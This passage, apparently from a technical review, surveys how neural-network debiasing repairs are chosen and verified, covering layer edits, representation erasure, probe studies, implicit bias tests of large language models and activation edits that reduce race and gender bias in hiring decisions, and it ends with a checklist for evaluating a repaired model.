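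CFKD also retrained only the final layer in these experiments, so its better results came from the additional images and the teacher's judgements, not from changing more of the network. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' view that a network can have useful features even when its predictions are badly biased.

### Choosing a repair and finding the groups

With two validation images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time in that group has a one-in-four chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 independent settings that each produce a model this unreliable, at least one will almost certainly score 100%. Delzer and Bender found that validation results predicted test results poorly for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings. Group DRO has fewer settings and gave steadier results.

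All the methods except CFKD also needed group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to recover the groups without labels using Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heat map for each prediction and looks for clusters of similar maps. It worked almost perfectly for background brightness but gave no usable labels for gender in the hair-colour task. In one of the watermark datasets, only 20% of the images it assigned to a small group belonged there. Automatic clustering usually failed even when the groups were visible in a plot, so the researchers had to draw the boundaries by hand, already knowing which cue to look for.

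Poor labels made most repairs less effective. For example, mean accuracy across groups on that watermark dataset was 51.3% before the repair, 57.0% after RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels, and 68.7% after RR-ClArC with correct labels. CBDebug's concept scores could also provide labels, but nobody has tested them in this comparison, and the model would need a concept for the cue.

### Editing a layer inside the network

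The best place to repair a network isn't always the final layer. Delzer and Bender found that P-ClArC worked best for background brightness when applied just after the first convolutional layer. For gender, the best position was somewhere in the middle and differed between the two versions of the dataset. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the layer to repair automatically and change its weights directly.

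Their method needs at least one pair of images that differ only in the cue, such as a skin lesion with a coloured patch beside it and the same photograph with the patch edited out. It measures how much each layer contributes to the difference between the two predictions, and also how far an edit in that layer could reduce it. In the chosen layer, the method makes the activations for the patched image produce the output that the clean image already produces. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $k$ its input from the patched image, the new weights are

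$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top.$$

The method solves for the vector $\Lambda$. $C$ summarises the inputs that the layer usually receives, which helps preserve the layer's other behaviour. The method then checks overall accuracy, chooses a layer again and repeats the edit, stopping when the gap between the predictions is small enough or accuracy has fallen too far.

Yang and colleagues tested it on a skin-lesion dataset in which coloured patches appear beside some benign lesions but no malignant ones. They edited ten images by hand, replacing the patches with skin from elsewhere in the picture.

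| Model | Images without patches (%) | Images with patches (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 20 cleaned images | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| Edit in the last feature layer, 10 cleaned images | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Edit in automatically chosen layers, 10 cleaned images | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

The edit removed almost all of the advantage that patches gave, and overall accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.0%. The model did not get any better at recognising lesions without patches. Patches occur only beside benign lesions, so the comparison cannot show whether the edited model would still make the most dangerous error, which is to call a malignant lesion benign when a patch lies next to it.

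Yang and colleagues added an artificial pattern to ImageNet pictures of one class. A single cleaned image reduced the gap from 10.4 points to 4.2, and 20 images reduced it to 2.1. A few examples are enough partly because the developer knows the cue and can remove it precisely. A patch or a printed pattern is easy to edit out, but a cue such as gender would be much harder to remove without changing anything else.

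### Repairs that strengthen another shortcut

Most of these experiments measure reliance on one known cue, but real data can contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) found that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. Suppose photographs of waterbirds usually show water and carry a particular photographer's watermark. If a developer rebalances the data so that water no longer predicts the label, the watermark may still predict it, and the retrained model may give the watermark more weight.

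Delzer and Bender considered only one cue per dataset and say the effect of several remains an open question. Their tissue slides happened to include a second cue. A few images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and in one version of the dataset all of these images showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the tint. A network repaired for tint alone could still use the bar as evidence of healthy tissue, and the researchers had no labels to check this.

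CBDebug can handle several cues at once because permutation weighting uses the scores of all the marked concepts. The students could mark a lake, a forest and a beach in the same session. But the weights don't account for unmarked cues, which become more useful to the model once the marked ones stop predicting the label.

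## Checking whether a debiased model has lost its bias

Higher accuracy after a repair does not show that the bias has gone, even for the cue that the repair targets. The developer has to check separately whether changing the cue still changes the predictions and, if so, whether the cue now pushes them in the opposite direction. A third check is whether the network's internal representation still holds information about the cue, which it can do even if the predictions do not depend on it.

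The table gives invented results for four versions of a toxicity classifier. The middle columns show the average change in the toxicity score after adding the name of a religion to a comment. The last column shows how often a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal representation, correctly detects whether a comment mentions a religion. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

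| Version | Change on harmless comments | Change on toxic comments | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | +0.30 | +0.15 | 95 |
| Repair that overshoots | −0.10 | −0.20 | 95 |
| Repair that stops the use of the cue | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Repair that erases the cue | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A developer who checked only whether the model still flags harmless comments about religion would accept all three repairs, including the one that overcorrects and would let abuse through whenever it named a religion.

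### A bias that changed direction

Wong and colleagues examined Debiased-BERT, a toxicity classifier that its developers had trained to avoid the bias in Toxic-BERT. As with Toxic-BERT, they fitted a sparse decision layer and drew word clouds for the model's features. Identity words no longer stood out as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words in the clouds for features that detect non-toxic comments. The model seemed to have the opposite bias, treating the mention of a group as a sign that a comment was harmless.

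To test this, they added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse version had labelled correctly. The label changed to non-toxic 74.4% of the time.

The evidence is weaker than that percentage suggests. In the paper's three printed examples, the scores fell from 0.52 to 0.49, from 0.52 to 0.48 and from 0.51 to 0.45. All three comments started within 0.02 of the 0.5 threshold, and even the largest fall, 0.06, can change the label only of a comment that scored below 0.56. Either most of the comments started close to the threshold or the word often had a larger effect than in the examples. The paper doesn't give the other starting scores, but they may well have been close together, because a strong elastic net penalty shrinks the weights and so narrows the range of scores.

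If the scores were bunched, almost any extra word might have changed many labels. Wong and colleagues could have checked this by adding a neutral word such as "furniture" to the same comments, but they report no such test. If "furniture" changed 70% of the labels, the religious meaning of "christianity" would explain very little, but if it changed only 5%, the case for a reversed bias would be strong. They also give results for only one identity word, so their results don't show how the model treats other religions, nationalities or sexual identities.

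With its original dense layer, Debiased-BERT labelled 62.2% of the same edited comments non-toxic. This figure may overstate how many labels the edit changed, because the researchers had chosen comments that the sparse version recognised as toxic, and the dense version may have already labelled some of them non-toxic. If the comments came from the balanced test set, the two versions' accuracy on that set limits how many. The dense version was 91.61% accurate, so it missed at most 16.8% of all toxic comments. The sparse version was 87.59% accurate, so it recognised at least 75.2% of them. The dense version could therefore have labelled at most 22% of the chosen comments non-toxic before the edit, which means the edit changed its label on at least 40%. The sparse layer probably did not cause the sensitivity, although the missing control weakens this conclusion too.

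Adding data to remove a bias can easily overcorrect it. Suppose 10% of the comments in a very large training set are toxic, but 300 of the 1,000 comments that name a certain religion are. Adding 2,000 harmless comments that name the religion lowers the toxic share of such comments to 10%, so the name no longer predicts the label. Adding 4,000 lowers the share to 6%, which makes the name evidence that a comment is not toxic.

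A reversal is easier to see when evaluators read the features that count against a label as well as those that count for it. The word clouds for toxic features alone would have made Debiased-BERT look unbiased. It also helps to keep the sign of every change in score and to average the absolute sizes of the changes as well. If one group's name raises the score by 0.2 and another's lowers it by 0.2, the signed average is zero, although the model is sensitive to both.

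### Better predictions from a more biased representation

Debiasing can also increase the amount of information about the cue inside the network. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested this in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, using BERT models, an earlier generation of language models. One cue they studied was word overlap in MultiNLI. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, models tend to answer that the second follows from the first.

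All the debiasing methods they tested use a weak model that learns the bias, so that the main model can concentrate on examples the bias gets wrong. The weak model can be a very small network, which tends to learn only easy cues. In one method, debiased focal loss, the main model minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\log p_m,$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label of example $i$. With $\gamma=2$, an example that the weak model gets right with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one to which it gives only 0.2 has a weight of 0.64.

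Mendelson and Belinkov then removed each trained model's final layer and trained a linear probe on the vector that BERT computes for the whole input. The probe predicted whether the two sentences overlapped in this way. The sentences overlapped in half of its examples, so guessing would again score 50%.

Accuracy alone is a crude measure for a probe, because a probe may need a great many examples to reach it. They therefore also measured compression, which depends on how quickly the probe learns. Imagine sending somebody the correct yes-or-no answers for all the examples, when the recipient already has BERT's vectors. Without a probe, each answer costs one bit. With one, the procedure is as follows:

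1. Send the answers for the first 2% of the examples at one bit each, and train the probe on them.
2. Use the probe to predict the answers for the next batch. An answer to which it gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
3. Retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat with larger batches until all the answers have been sent.

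The compression score is the number of bits needed to encode the answers without the probe, divided by the number needed with it. The MultiNLI overlap task had 18,542 training examples, so encoding its answers takes 18,542 bits without a probe. The third column below converts the scores into bits using that figure. The last column gives accuracy on counterexamples from the HANS test set, where the two sentences share words but the second does not follow from the first.

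| BERT model | Compression | Cost of the answers (bits) | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy on counterexamples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 13,200 | 59.7 | – |
| Before training on MultiNLI | 1.9 | 9,800 | 77.4 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 5,800 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 3,800 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

Debiasing nearly doubled accuracy on the counterexamples, but it also made the cue easier to read from the representation. Encoding the answers took about 2,000 fewer bits after debiasing, a drop from 0.31 to 0.20 bits per answer. Ordinary training had already reduced the total by about 4,000 bits compared with the model before training, so most of the information about the cue did not come from debiasing.

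The pattern was common but not universal. Mendelson and Belinkov compared robustness with compression for seven combinations of dataset and cue, and the correlation was positive in six, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation words in MultiNLI, at −0.26. Each correlation covered only six to eight models. On SNLI, a similar dataset, two of the debiased models had lower compression for overlap than the ordinary one, although they did better on the counterexamples. The most direct evidence comes from varying the strength of a single method. When Mendelson and Belinkov increased $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, compression on MultiNLI rose.

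They acknowledge that this may not be a bad thing. A model that compares "The judge thanked the lawyer" with "The lawyer thanked the judge" may do better if it represents the word overlap clearly and then checks the word order. Negation words also contribute to a sentence's meaning. They studied cues that were dataset artefacts, and they extend the warning to social bias only by analogy.

### Gender in word vectors and image labels

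Two earlier studies found social information that remained after an attempt to remove it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined word embeddings, the fixed vectors that language software used for individual words before models such as BERT. One well-known debiasing method took the direction from "she" to "he" as the gender direction and removed it from the vector of every word that has no gender by definition. "Nurse", for example, was then no closer to "she" than to "he".

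After the repair, "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because removing the gender direction changes most distances between words very little. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before the repair and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide them into two groups. The groups matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the repair. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%.

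These were the most gendered words in a vocabulary of about 26,000, so the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary words. Some of the clustering must reflect meaning, since "nurse" and "caregiver" would be neighbours even if as many men as women did both jobs. But the source of the clustering matters little for a classifier that screens job applications. Gonen and Goldberg point out that such a classifier could learn to favour men from stereotypical words in past résumés, without using any word that names a gender.

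Balancing the training data does not necessarily remove such information either. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), Wang, Zhao and colleagues selected photographs so that each label appeared about equally often with men and with women. They trained networks to recognise objects in the COCO dataset and activities in the imSitu dataset, then trained a second classifier to guess the person's gender from each network's output scores. It was right 63.2% of the time on COCO and 74.8% on imSitu. The same kind of classifier was right only 53.2% of the time on COCO and 54.0% on imSitu when it guessed from the correct labels instead.

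Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on things nobody labelled. For example, children might often appear in cooking scenes, and might appear more often with women across the whole dataset. Part of the difference may arise simply because the output scores are detailed numbers, which can hold more information than the yes-or-no correct labels. Gender was also hard to hide in the photographs themselves. When the researchers blacked out every person in the full, unbalanced COCO set, gender could still be predicted correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the original pictures.

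### Testing whether the network uses the information

A common reply to all these studies is that a network may not use everything it encodes. If a feature for water has zero weight in the decision layer, a probe can still detect water, but water cannot affect the prediction through that feature. Last-layer retraining is an extreme case because it leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so a probe on the deep features detects the background exactly as well after the repair as before.

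A successful probe shows that the information is available in the model's features, but it doesn't prove that the model is biased. The information still matters if somebody later refits the decision layer on skewed data or uses the same features for another task. To test whether the current predictions depend on the information, a researcher can erase it and see whether the predictions change.

The simplest methods erase only what a linear classifier can detect. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ to predict gender, say, from a representation $x$, and then removes the part of $x$ that the classifier uses:

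$$x'=x-\frac{x\cdot\theta}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta.$$

If $x$ is (2, 1) and $\theta$ is (3, 4), removing the component of $x$ along $\theta$ leaves (0.8, −0.6), for which the classifier's score is zero. Another direction may hold similar information, so the method trains a new classifier on the changed representations and repeats the step. A later method, LEACE, achieves perfect linear erasure by making the average representation the same for both groups.

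Equal averages do not rule out a more complicated pattern that distinguishes the groups. Suppose men's representations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and women's are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), and logistic regression can do no better than give everyone a 50% probability of being a man. But multiplying the two numbers identifies the group every time, because the product is 1 for men and −1 for women.

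*Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) found that after INLP, a linear classifier could recover the gender leaning of word embeddings with only 55.0% accuracy, but a non-linear one reached 94.4%. The paper's own method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), replaces INLP's linear classifier with a small neural network and moves each representation to that network's decision boundary. This reduced the non-linear classifier's accuracy to 69.9%.

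They also tested whether erasure changes a classifier's decisions, using the professional biographies in Bias in Bios. The classifier predicted which of 28 occupations each person had from BERT's representation of their biography. For each occupation, they compared how often it correctly identified men and women. If it recognised 80% of male surgeons and 65% of female surgeons, for example, the gap would be 15 percentage points. The table gives the root mean square of the gaps across all occupations.

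| Representation | Occupation accuracy (%) | Gender gap (points) | Gender recovered by a non-linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.89 | 15.55 | 99.32 |
| After INLP | 75.65 | 13.52 | 95.77 |
| After IGBP | 78.80 | 9.87 | 69.72 |

The gap narrowed most when the least gender information remained, as expected if the occupation classifier had been using that information. But erasing gender can also remove information about occupations that are more common among men or women, and both methods lowered accuracy. A useful control would erase the same amount of unrelated information and measure the gap again. Nearly ten points of the gap remained after IGBP, which could be due to the gender information it left behind or to another cause.

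### Unbiased answers and biased associations

Probing and erasure need access to a model's internals, which companies seldom give for their leading language models. Researchers have instead looked for tasks that reveal associations the models do not express when asked directly. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) began with OpenAI's GPT-4, which did well on existing bias tests. On questions that didn't contain enough information to decide between two people, it correctly answered 98% of the time that it couldn't tell.

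They then adapted a psychological test of association. The model receives two names or group terms and a list of words, and has to write one of the two after each word. For the names Julia and Ben, with words about weddings and offices, the score is

$$\frac{\text{wedding words given to Julia}}{\text{all words given to Julia}}+\frac{\text{office words given to Ben}}{\text{all words given to Ben}}-1.$$

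The score is 1 when the answers follow the stereotype completely, 0 when there is no association, and −1 when they completely reverse the stereotype. In one response about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities and arts, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences, for a score of 0.43. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

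In the most extreme example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". This example is also the hardest to interpret, because "white" and "black" are colours as well as racial terms, and English uses them for good and bad in contexts unrelated to people. The association was weaker, but did not disappear, when the test used names of African origin instead.

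Bai and colleagues also had the models make decisions. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive one. Biases were smaller when it considered one person at a time. To link associations with decisions, they had GPT-4 do both tasks in the same prompt. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times higher for each one-point rise in the association score. This may overstate the connection, because GPT-4's own stereotyped word list was in its context when it made the decision.

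*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same contrast in later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest version of Llama 3.1. These models showed little stereotyping in explicit answers but significant stereotyping in implicit tests. Some of the implicit stereotyping responds to changes in the prompt. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), prompting ChatGPT to question its own answer led it to point out the bias in its associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces implicit bias in some cases but not others.

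### Hiring decisions in a realistic setting

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview a candidate, which is much closer to what an employer would ask of a model than a word-association task. They used real résumés and changed only the signals of race and gender, such as the name. Every prompt included an instruction to avoid bias. In a simple version of the task, these instructions worked, and the four open models showed differences of less than 2% between Black and white candidates.

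Adding ordinary details about the employer brought bias back, so a developer who had tested only the simple version would have declared all these models fair. When the prompt included the company's name, location and a description of its culture, the difference for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed differences of 6 to 9% when they had to answer yes or no. Asking models to reason first removed the bias, but the bias returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

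Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Bai and colleagues mostly found the opposite for race and gender. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and tasks, but a test of associations evidently cannot predict which group a model will favour in a particular job. The cause of the bias is unclear. Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity in the company descriptions caused it, but similar bias remained after they removed that language. The instructions against bias stayed in the prompts, so the bias could still be an overreaction to them.

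The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, and also had GPT-4o review it, but found none. They looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of the explanations acknowledged either. Comparing decisions on matched résumés revealed the bias, but someone reading the explanations one at a time would see only plausible reasons.

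### Removing the signal inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' activations while they ran. For race and for gender, they took the difference between a layer's average activations for the two groups, rescaled it and used it as a direction $u$ of length 1. They calculated the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along this direction and replaced every activation $v$ with

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

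If the group averages along $u$ are 2 and 4, the edit moves every activation to the midpoint, 3, along that direction. P-ClArC, the image repair described earlier, makes the same kind of edit but moves activations to the average for images without the cue. Karvonen and Marks applied the midpoint edit at every layer and every token.

The edit reduced bias to below 2.5% in every case, and usually to below 1%. The researchers had calculated the directions from short artificial texts, so the result did not depend on examples of the résumés or company descriptions. The edit also worked when the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network. Given that hint, the unedited models had favoured graduates of historically Black colleges. This supports the view that the models had inferred race from the college, although colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige.

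The cost varied between models. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 | 79.82 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67 | 75.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29 | 76.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19 | 69.48 |

Setting the activations to zero along the direction, a simpler edit than moving them to the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks also cite Nguyen and Tan, whose different internal edit removed only about half of the bias and generalised poorly to new prompts. So internal edits need testing in new contexts as much as instructions do.

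Changing the activations changed the decisions, which is better evidence than a probe could provide that the models used the information. But the edit is linear, and Karvonen and Marks did not test whether a non-linear probe could still recover race or gender from the edited activations. They wanted to remove the influence of race and gender on decisions, and did not establish how much information about either the models still represent. Their tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. Newer models may respond differently to the same prompts.

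### A checklist for a repaired model

1. Change only the cue in inputs that played no part in the repair, and record the scores as well as the labels. Do this separately for each correct label.
2. Make an equally large change that has nothing to do with the cue, such as adding a neutral word, and compare the effects.
3. Report the direction and the size of the effect for each identity word or background.
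4. Measure accuracy for every combination of label and cue, and look for groups that have become worse.
5. Read the features that count against each label as well as those that count for it.
6. Train linear and non-linear probes before and after the repair. If they still detect the cue, repeat the other tests whenever anyone refits the model or reuses its features.
7. Erase the cue from the representation and check whether the predictions change, with an erasure of unrelated information as a control.
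8. Repeat the tests with the full prompts and documents that users will supply, including indirect signals of the cue, and compare decisions instead of relying on the model's stated reasons.
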